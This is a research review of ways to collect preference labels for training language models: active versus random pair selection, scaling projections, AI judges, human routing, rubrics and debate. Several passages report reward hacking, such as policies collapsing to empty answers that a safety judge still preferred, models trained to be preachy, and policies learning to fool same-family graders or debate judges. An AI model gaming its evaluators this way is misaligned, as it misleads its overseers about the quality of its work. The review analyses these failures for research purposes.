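Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, independently tested a method similar to infomax. Thirty language models wrote the responses, and an AI judge labelled one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts. Fine-tuning a model on pairs chosen for uncertainty raised its average score on four benchmarks by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 points for random pairs. The two kinds of pairs worked about equally well for training reward models. Pairs with a large predicted difference in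 quality did much better, adding 12 to 13 points, and fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of them helped more than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs.

These results are compatible with Google DeepMind's. Melikidze and colleagues trained the final model directly on the labelled pairs, so it learned little from pairs of similarly good responses. In the DeepMind system, the uncertain pairs mainly serve to improve the reward model, which then chooses pairs of best and worst responses to train the policy. If this explains the difference, the benefit depends on the whole system, and a team that adopted only the selection rule might gain nothing. Another 2026 study of language models also found that random selection did just as well.

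The evidence from human labellers is stronger for online collection than for active selection. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection, and labellers preferred the online model's summaries. Zhou and Biyik used crowd-sourced human labels for simulated control tasks, and active selection did not beat random selection with any of the methods they tested.

### How ten becomes a thousand

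To project beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to offline RLHF and to information-directed exploration:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Writing a₀ and b₀ for offline RLHF and a₁ and b₁ for the new method, m offline labels match n of the new method's when:

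(m/a₀)^b₀ = (n/a₁)^b₁

Therefore m is proportional to n^r, where r = b₁/b₀, and the gain, m/n, is proportional to n^(r−1). If r were 1, the gain would stay at ten however many labels people supplied.

When n grows 50-fold, from 20,000 labels to 1 million, the claimed gain grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So 50^(r−1) = 100, and r is about 2.2. For example, if ten times as many offline labels cut the share of lost comparisons from 40% to 35%, ten times as many of the new method's labels would cut it from 40% to about 30%.

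The next table shows how much the projection depends on r, keeping the gain at 20,000 labels fixed at 10.

| Ratio of exponents, r | Gain at 5,000 labels | Gain at 100,000 labels | Gain at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 22 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 3.3 | 36 | 230 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 67 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 110 | 3,500 |

(The row for 2.2 uses the unrounded value, 2.18.) Lowering r from 2.2 to 1.8 removes more than three quarters of the projected gain. Small errors in the measured win rates could easily shift r by that much, because on a nearly flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels. For example, if b were 0.1, mistaking a win rate of 70% for 71% would change the estimated number of labels by 40%.

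The experiment also could not be used to check any gain much above ten. To measure a gain of 67 at 100,000 labels, the researchers would have needed a model trained on 6.7 million offline labels, but they had prompts for only 200,000. The final projection extends the offline curve to one billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they had prompts for.

Both curves also depend on the assumption that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiment, every method's curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward model. They trained only a small network on top of a fixed one, so the 2026 system may improve for longer. If its win rate also levels off before 1 million labels, the gain will be smaller than projected.

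The calculated gain will be larger if offline RLHF levels off before the new method does. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that additional data soon brought limited benefit, although Meta's reward models were still improving after 1.4 million labels. If offline RLHF could never reach a given win rate, no number of labels would be enough and the calculated gain would be infinite. The new method would still need the same number of hours of labelling.

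The thousandfold saving is relative to collecting 1 billion comparisons, which nobody would attempt because, at two minutes each, they would take about 17,000 working years. The new method needs 1 million, which would take 17 working years. That is probably less than Meta's project took, but still a great deal of work.

The table's second column matters more for slow tasks. If r is 2.2, the gain shrinks just as quickly with fewer labels, to about twofold at 5,000 and to nothing at about 2,800. The fitted curve may not be accurate for so few labels, and in 2024 infomax did well early on. Even so, a method whose advantage grows with the number of labels is least useful where each label takes an expert an hour and a project can collect only a few thousand.

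### From the simulated teacher to people

Asghari and colleagues expect their results to carry over to human labellers because the simulated choices come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model they trained. The choices are therefore too complex for the policy or its reward model to represent exactly, as human choices may also be. Using a larger model is a reasonable precaution, since a learner could look unrealistically efficient if the simulated labeller were a copy of its own reward model.

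The simulated teacher differs from people in more than the complexity of its choices. It turns its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner's reward model also assumes. Its choices also aren't affected by fatigue or carelessness, as a person's can be.

The simulated labels were imperfect. The 2024 version of the program gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. Two human labellers agreed 72% to 73% of the time in the studies by Stiennon and Ouyang and their colleagues, but they were judging different comparisons, so the figures don't show that the program was noisier than people would have been on the same pairs. The program matched about three quarters of held-out human judgements, and either it or the labeller may have been wrong on the rest.

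The same program also graded the finished models. If it overrates long answers or a confident tone, a more efficient learner will start exploiting that sooner, and its win rate will rise as if its answers had improved. Ye and Benton could see their story-writing model begin to exploit its grader because a stronger model also scored the stories. In Google DeepMind's experiment, no second judge scored the results.

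Collecting labels from people this way would also be awkward. For 20,000 labels, the system updates more than 300 times and needs answers to 64 questions each time. Suppose 64 people answer one question each, taking two minutes on average, and then wait for the slowest, who takes six. Waiting raises the total human time from about 670 hours to 2,000. Offline collection of 200,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours without any waiting, so the tenfold saving in labels becomes a little over a threefold saving in human time. A queue of questions would keep people busy, but some of their answers would concern a slightly older policy. Ziegler and colleagues had such a queue in 2019 and still gave up online collection.

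No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human labellers. Google DeepMind deliberately omitted from the paper some of the details needed to reproduce the method.

The tasks were fairly simple by the standards of 2026, with a single prompt and a single response each. One of the paper's examples of a better response is to a multiple-choice problem about walking speed, where the offline model concludes that none of the options is right. A program could have graded that problem without human labels. Asghari and colleagues leave longer conversations and AI agents to future work. In both, a good choice may bring rewards only much later, so they suggest adding a model that predicts future rewards. They also expect that people will need AI's help to compare responses as the responses become more complex.

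## The 2026 test in which random selection did as well

Google DeepMind's tenfold gain came partly from collecting labels online and partly from choosing the questions, and the two effects are hard to separate. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of questions alone. It compared two methods that both collected labels online and differed only in which responses they sent to the judge. Active selection brought no consistent improvement over random selection and made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

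### Training a policy without a reward model

Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In ordinary RLHF, the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point, so the best policy raises a response's probability only as far as the reward justifies. DPO uses this relationship in reverse and reads a reward off the change in probability:

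implied reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the judge's choices as probable as possible. Suppose β is 0.2, and the policy makes response A four times as likely as the reference model does and response B half as likely. The implied rewards are 0.28 and −0.14, so the formula gives A about a 60% chance of being chosen.

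Each adjustment is stronger when the judge's answer is more surprising. Its strength is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to the judge's choice, which here is 0.4 if A wins and 0.6 if B wins.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, if the losing one falls further. The probability they lose goes to text that nobody has judged.

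### The selection rule

The rule comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). It first ranks prompts by entropy, a measure of how widely the policy's probability is spread over possible responses, and keeps the highest-ranked prompts. It estimates entropy by sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities. Each response's negative logarithm is a sum over its words, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher. Human labellers would also have more to read for those prompts.

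From the remaining prompts, the rule picks the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied reward. Oh and colleagues call the whole rule uncertainty-based, but this step selects the pairs whose winner the policy is most certain about. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to catch confident mistakes, which cause the strongest adjustments. If the policy gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the adjustment has a strength of 0.9 when the policy is wrong and 0.1 when it is right. For a toss-up, the strength is always 0.5. By strength alone, a 90% pair is therefore more useful on average than a toss-up only if the policy is wrong more than half the time, although the policy may also learn more from a confident pair because its responses may differ more.

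The rule did help in the 2024 tests, which used two models with about 800 million parameters, labels from GPT-4 and nine runs of each method. One model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. With 256 labels, picking the largest gaps gave a win rate of 82% against the starting model, compared with 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, the rates were 90% and 88%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final win rates against human-written summaries were 60% for the largest gaps and 56% for random selection. Adding the entropy step brought no consistent benefit. Muldrew and colleagues recommended leaving it out, but Oh and colleagues kept it.

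### Twenty-seven comparisons

Oh and colleagues trained four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from two public datasets and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. All the labels came from AI judges: a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), a safety-focused one (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge then compared the trained policy with its starting point to produce the win rate. As a separate check, the researchers measured accuracy on seven standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

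The table shows six of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Task and model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in test accuracy, random (points) | Change in test accuracy, active (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | DeBERTa | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
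| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Active selection had the higher average win rate in ten of the 27 combinations. In six of those ten, random selection's average test accuracy had fallen by more than nine points, so active selection was beating runs that had gone badly wrong. In the other four, it led by at most two percentage points. Random selection did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had final win rates of 53% to 58% with random selection and 49% to 52% with active selection, so active selection hardly improved on the model's starting point.

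The only benefit Oh and colleagues found was that active selection sometimes prevented collapses in weaker models. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness under random selection, but almost none under active selection. The spread between runs suggests that these averages mostly reflect one of three runs losing nearly 30 points. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of more than nine points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If each of these also came from one bad run, random selection had six collapses in 81 runs and active selection had three in 81, a difference that could easily be chance.

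### High win rates from broken models

Some of the policies with the highest win rates had become useless. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 training steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 they were all empty, yet Beaver preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time, probably because it is a safety-focused judge and an empty response can't contain anything harmful. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels discussed whether an election had been rigged.

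This is reward hacking, and collecting labels online did not stop it. In the Atari experiments, fresh labels corrected the policy because people could see the bad behaviour and rate it lower. Here the fresh labels came from a judge that favoured the empty responses, which a person would have noticed at once. The win rates came from the same judge, so without the accuracy tests these runs would have looked like successes.

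The form of DPO used may have made collapses more likely, since it allows the probability of both responses in a pair to fall. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Google DeepMind's nudge has a similar effect.

### The rest of the evidence

Several other studies have found that active selection helps language models, though they select different things. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists methods that look for diverse prompts, pairs with high Fisher information, or pairs that would change the policy's implied reward the most. Lin et al. (2026) use the last of these methods in *ActiveDPO* and report that it outperformed existing methods on several models and real preference datasets. The gain Zhao and Jun found was in predicting human judgements, not in training a policy.

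Xu and colleagues come closest to repeating Oh and colleagues' test. They collected four rounds of 300 labels on mathematics and physics problems, with GPT-5 as the judge and the correct answers at hand. A rule combining entropy and certainty beat random selection by five points on school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and by eight points on physics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It made a difference of about a point or less on competition mathematics with either model, and on school mathematics with Qwen, which got 88% right before training. As they describe it, their certainty step favours the pairs that the policy is least sure about, which is the opposite of the original, so the study supports active selection but not the rule that Oh and colleagues tested.

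Oh and colleagues think that modern models learn so much before this stage that they need only small adjustments, and that almost any pair of their responses is informative enough for this. The school mathematics results fit this explanation. The physics results suggest that what matters is how much the model still has to learn about the task, and even a capable model may have a lot to learn.

Selecting pairs with large gaps sometimes works. It did for Melikidze and colleagues in DPO, but their responses came from 30 models of very different ability, and a separate ensemble trained on the labels predicted the gaps. Oh and colleagues used pairs from a single policy, which also estimated the gaps, so the gaps were probably smaller and the estimates worse. Even with responses from 30 models, double Thompson sampling, the best rule in Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, did worse than random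 selection because it often paired two strong responses. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, reports that studies contradict one another on whether large or small gaps make better training pairs.

Another way to explore is to change the training without changing how pairs are chosen. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for kinds of responses that past comparisons have hardly covered. After three rounds, the win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary online DPO. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where the labels came from running the programs, the bonus raised the share solved from 14.5% to 18.8%.

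*Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) explains why selection fails with few labels. The study tested six rules for choosing examples on three models and three language pairs. With 100 example translations, the rules significantly beat random selection in only seven of 54 cases, and chance alone would produce about three.

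They then trained each model on 100 different random sets of 100 examples and measured how informative and how varied each set was. Together, these measures explained only 5% to 15% of the differences in translation quality. The order of the training examples mattered more than which examples were used. The selection rules also tended to avoid sentences the model already translated well, although training on those sentences gave the best results.

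Example translations are a kind of demonstration, so the findings may not apply to comparisons. They do suggest that, instead of selecting examples, researchers could train on the same examples in several orders and keep the best result. This takes more computing but no more human time, apart from the time spent on the examples needed to tell which result is best.

### How both 2026 results can be right

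Google DeepMind compared its full method with offline RLHF, while Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, one of which selected at random. If online collection produced most of Google DeepMind's tenfold gain, the random method would have had most of that benefit too. *AERO* (2026) cites two earlier studies that attribute the advantage of online methods to labels on the current policy's own responses, and both of Oh and colleagues' methods used such labels.

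The selection rules are also nearly opposites. Suppose all 100 members of Google DeepMind's ensemble give one response a 95% chance of winning. The ensemble's ranking would put that pair last, but Oh and colleagues' ranking would put it near the top if the policy also gave that response a 95% chance. Google DeepMind's system also collected labels for every prompt, whereas the entropy step drops some prompts, so the labels cover a narrower range.

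Finally, a good question may help more in Google DeepMind's system. In DPO, a label affects the policy only through the pair it belongs to, but Asghari and colleagues also used each label to improve their reward model.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Google DeepMind's policy had 9 billion parameters and the largest in the other study had 7 billion. Both are small by current standards, and selection might work better or worse in the largest models. AI judges provided the labels in both studies, so neither measured human time. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and their result is good evidence against using that rule with DPO. It is much weaker evidence about choosing questions by ensemble disagreement, which failed on Atari in 2018 but has no published test of this kind in online DPO.

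### When the extra computing is worth paying for

Oh and colleagues conclude that the twentyfold overhead makes even small gains hard to justify. That is true when a program answers instantly, but a person's answer may cost far more than the computing. A cycle of selection and training on one graphics processor took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. At $2 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost just under 10 cents, or about 0.15 cents per label if the cycle yields 64 labels, the batch size in the study.

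The next table shows the share of labels that active selection would have to save to cover this cost if labellers are paid $15 an hour.

| Time per answer | Labour per answer | Saving needed, 64 labels per cycle | Saving needed, one label per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.7 cents | 8% | 85% |
| 2 minutes | 50 cents | 0.3% | 16% |
| 1 hour | $15 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

For answers that take minutes, even a small saving in labels therefore justifies the computing, as long as each cycle yields a reasonable number of labels. The computing can also be reduced. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the computing needed for selection to a third by generating responses for only a small share of the candidate prompts.

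Computing adds to the human time needed if people have to wait for it. If 64 labellers each answer one two-minute question per cycle and then sit idle until the next, each label takes 129 seconds of a person's time with random selection and 301 seconds with active selection. Active selection would then have to cut the number of labels by 57% to break even. Larger batches or a queue of questions would avoid most of the waiting.

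The chosen questions may also take longer to answer. If preferring high-entropy prompts makes the average response 30% longer, and reading time rises in proportion, the rule must cut the number of labels by 23% just to break even on human time. If a question would otherwise take two minutes to answer, the extra 36 seconds cost 15 cents, about 100 times as much as the computing.

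## Letting AI models do the judging

Choosing better questions reduces the number that people have to answer, but having a language model answer most of them saves far more human time. The experiments with simulated teachers used AI models in place of people because real labels cost too much. In the methods below, the AI model is meant to be the judge, and people write its instructions, check its work or take over the cases it is likely to get wrong.

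### Sixteen written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, one of which was to prefer whichever response sounded more like a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

Training began with a model that would help with almost anything. The model wrote a response to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, then went through four rounds of criticising the response according to a randomly chosen principle and rewriting it. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

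The new model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a second model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a principle. If the second model gave one response a 70% chance of being better, the reward model learned to predict 70%, which worked much better than rounding up to 100%. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

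People still made more than two fifths of the comparisons. At two minutes each, these would have taken them about 4,500 hours, and the AI model's share would have taken them about 6,100 more. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made over 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

In those tests, the new models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was not quite fair, because the testers had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. The people who labelled the older training data had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded dodging. But this also shows an advantage of written principles, because the researchers could change their definition of a good answer by rewriting a few sentences instead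 of collecting the labels again.

The method was also vulnerable to reward hacking. Models trained for too long became preachy and told users who asked offensive questions that they were "valued". The researchers noticed this by reading the answers, and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

### Six cents against 67

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They took existing datasets of paired responses and trained one policy on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People then compared the two policies' responses with each other and with the starting model's.

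| Task | AI labels against starting model | Human labels against starting model | AI labels against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the table is statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harm, people rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model.

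Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons of summaries would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The AI price covers two readings of each pair, with the order reversed, because the model sometimes favoured whichever response came first. The human price is based on a labelling service's charge per word, so it doesn't measure the hours people spent. Neither price includes the work of setting up the labelling.

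The AI labels matched human judgements on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% of cases in which two people agree, but they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are easier to judge. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted people's choices less well than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries, and 68% against 76% for helpfulness). Yet people liked the resulting policies equally well, so some of the AI model's mistakes evidently did little harm.

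In another version, the AI model scored every response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained, with no reward model in between. People preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version that used a reward model and an AI judge of the same size. Because the AI judge is always available, it can score the policy's current responses, which gives the benefit of online collection without needing people on hand.

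### What people still add

According to Lambert, AI feedback began as a substitute for human comparisons and has since grown to include grading against written criteria. Human labels are still useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI trained its reward models on 26 million pairs of responses, almost none of which a person had looked at.

People first labelled a small "gold" set of pairs under strict rules. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples. A reward model was trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones. For each gold pair it got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs for more labelling, and it retrieved fewer when the model was right but unsure. Eight rounds produced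 about a million pairs. The reward models and language models then filtered and relabelled tens of millions more with no further human work.

Liu and colleagues measured how much different ways of filtering new data helped in the first round. Filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the language models alone.

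The care people took also mattered. Their labels added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 points when they had AI-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools. The most useful labels were therefore probably also the slowest to produce, which is practical if a project needs only a few.

Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from combining human and AI labels, but they added AI labels to a large human set. Liu and colleagues added human judgement to data that AI models had mostly labelled. Together, the results suggest that human labels contain something AI labels lack, and that AI labels less often add anything to human ones.

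### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A million judgements of five minutes each would take a person 83,333 hours, or about 42 working years. Checking 1% of them takes 833 hours. If an AI judge is wrong 10% of the time, people can use a random check of that size to estimate its error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but they will correct only 1,000 of its 100,000 mistakes. If they instead check cases that the judge gets wrong 40% of the time, they will correct about 4,000 in the same 833 hours.

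Routing methods try to find those cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested one at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. People checked the facts in these sentences, as did an AI with a search engine. The AI judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. The system accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

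This sent 280 sentences to people, who judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Over the whole set, the AI did better than people (87.7% against 80.6%), and the combination reached 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone is statistically significant but amounts to about 30 sentences. The researchers also picked the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably inflates it somewhat.

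The saving in human time is larger. Each sentence had 5.5 human ratings on average, and people completed about 25 ratings an hour, so rating every sentence took about 420 hours. The 280 doubtful sentences account for about 61 of those hours, if they took no longer to rate than the others.

Showing people the evidence the AI had found raised the combined accuracy further, to 91.3%. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people add less when the AI alone is already better than they are. In the same year, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in AI answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

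*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported a bigger reduction in human labelling when training on comparisons. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and a reward model trained on the labels. The system then picked out pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label or barely agreed, since those labels were the most likely to be wrong. It reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, and people labelled the next most doubtful pairs. Each human label counted four times in the next round of training.

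With human labels for 6% of a dataset of chatbot conversations, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on new pairs, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%. A policy trained on the result won 58.1% of comparisons with the model it started from, while one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7% and one trained only on AI labels won 49.2%. At two minutes per pair, labeling 6% of 161,000 pairs would take 322 hours, compared with 5,367 hours for all of them. If those doubtful pairs took five minutes each, the total would be about 800 hours.

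But the "human" answers in this experiment came from the existing dataset, not from new labelling. Xu and colleagues had first reversed a quarter of them to match a reward model trained on the originals, because they judged that many were mistakes. The corrected answers did train a better policy than the originals, according to an AI judge. However, the reversals also made the answers easier for a reward model to predict, which favours a method that relies on one. If people labelled the data afresh, the required share of human labels could be well above 6%, since they would find the doubtful pairs harder than most.

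The next table applies these shares to the million judgements, with one person per case.

| Share that people judge | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|
| All | 83,333 |
| 14.6%, as in Jain and colleagues' test | 12,200 |
| 6%, as in Xu and colleagues' test | 5,000 |
| 1% | 833 |

### Criteria that an expert writes once

A comparison covers only two answers, while a list of criteria, often called a rubric, can apply to any answer to the same question. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write that a good answer tells the reader when to call an ambulance, asks about other symptoms and doesn't guess at a diagnosis. An AI model then checks each answer against each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

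Suppose an expert takes two hours to write criteria for a task. Covering 500 tasks takes 1,000 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for 5,000 comparisons that take an hour each. More importantly, the expert's hours don't increase when the policy changes or writes more answers. This partly solves the problem of labels becoming outdated, because the criteria still apply to answers written after them.

The saving is real only if the AI model applies the criteria well. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared AI graders with human experts on 940 criteria. The grader it selected, Qwen3-32B, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 with the experts. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the AI and the experts each mark half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.76 means they agree on 88% of them. A much smaller grader reached 0.58, or 79% agreement on the same assumption,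 and medical models trained with it did worse.

AI graders seem to agree with experts much more when given specific yes-or-no criteria. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, an AI grader's agreement with a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 with broad principles to 0.79 with a tree of yes-or-no questions.

Some projects also use a language model to write the grading criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model writes them from a reference answer and sorts them into essential criteria, important criteria, optional criteria and pitfalls to avoid. People can then check criteria instead of writing them. For the medical model *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), 4 of 130 filtered rubrics failed a human check. However, this kind of check can catch a bad criterion more easily than a missing one, because the checker has to think of the missing criterion themselves.

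### Helping people judge what they cannot judge alone

Routing and criteria both assume that somebody can recognise a good answer. In a 2018 research agenda, Jan Leike and others at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks where people can't judge answers unaided. One example was a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take too long, so people first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar. These assistants then help people judge the novels. A system trained this way can itself become an assistant for judging something harder.

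Each assistant needs its own human labels. Suppose four assistants need 5,000 comparisons each, and each comparison takes a person two minutes. The labelling then takes 667 hours. If the assistants cut the time for each of 5,000 final judgements from an hour to 15 minutes, those judgements take 1,250 hours, and total human time falls from 5,000 hours to 1,917. The saving depends on the assistants' narrow jobs being easier to judge than the whole task. A mistake in an early assistant also carries over to everything that people judge with its help.

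*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested a related idea by having people judge an AI model's answers and then its critiques of answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the model's answers were right 46% of the time. People who criticised those answers were right 53% of the time, and people who criticised the model's critiques were right 56% of the time, which still makes them a poor source of labels. On an English exam with a larger model, criticising the model's critique took people an average of 15 minutes, about a third less than the 22 minutes they took to answer a question unaided.

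In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as another way to help the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can follow an argument on a subject they could not have researched alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

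Carro and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted combination of several judges' votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The debate group started lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

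In earlier tests, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and to help much less when they had no such advantage.

A debate also takes time to read. These debates had three turns of up to 100 words on each side, so they ran to at most 600 words, or two to three minutes of reading. This saves time only if the judge would otherwise have spent longer on research. The main benefit of debate is therefore that it might let people judge work they could not otherwise assess, however long they spent.

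### When the judge's mistakes become the target

A policy learns whatever its judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Some human mistakes vary from one labeller to the next and average out over many labels, but a single AI model tends to make the same mistake every time. To find out whether the model is wrong, people have to judge the same answers themselves, which takes up the human time the model was meant to save.

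*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in models trained on medical criteria. When an outside AI judge scored the answers, training raised their coverage by 5.5 points but lowered their score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points. When the judge came from the same family as the one used in training, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell by only 8.2. Before training, the same-family judge passed answers that the outside judge failed on 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on about 45% of them. The policy had evidently learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates.

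One reply is that human labels contain mistakes too, and that people liked Lee and colleagues' policies equally well whether they were trained on human or AI labels. That is good evidence for summaries and short conversations, which people can judge in a few minutes. It is weak evidence for work that people find hard to check, where the test would not reveal a shared blind spot.

People need much less time to measure an AI judge's mistakes than to do all the judging themselves. The number of judgements they must check depends on the precision required, not on how many labels the AI model produces. Checking a random sample of 1,000 judgements, at five minutes each, takes 83 hours and measures an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. The medical results show that one check before training is not enough, because the judge became less reliable as the policy changed. Checking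 ten such samples during training would take only 833 hours.

Random checks can miss the judge's rare mistakes. But as in the Atari experiments, a policy that exploits a mistake produces more examples of it, so later checks are more likely to find it. People then have to recognise what is wrong and correct the judge.

Using several AI judges is cheaper than using people, and an outside judge exposed the problem in the medical models. But different models can make the same mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graders with medical experts' pass-or-fail decisions on more than 3,000 criteria, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. Three leading models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Requiring all three to agree gave a score of 80.5, no better than the best of them alone.

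Debate also helps AI judges less reliably than it helps people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. They cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, there was less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback, but in the other, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

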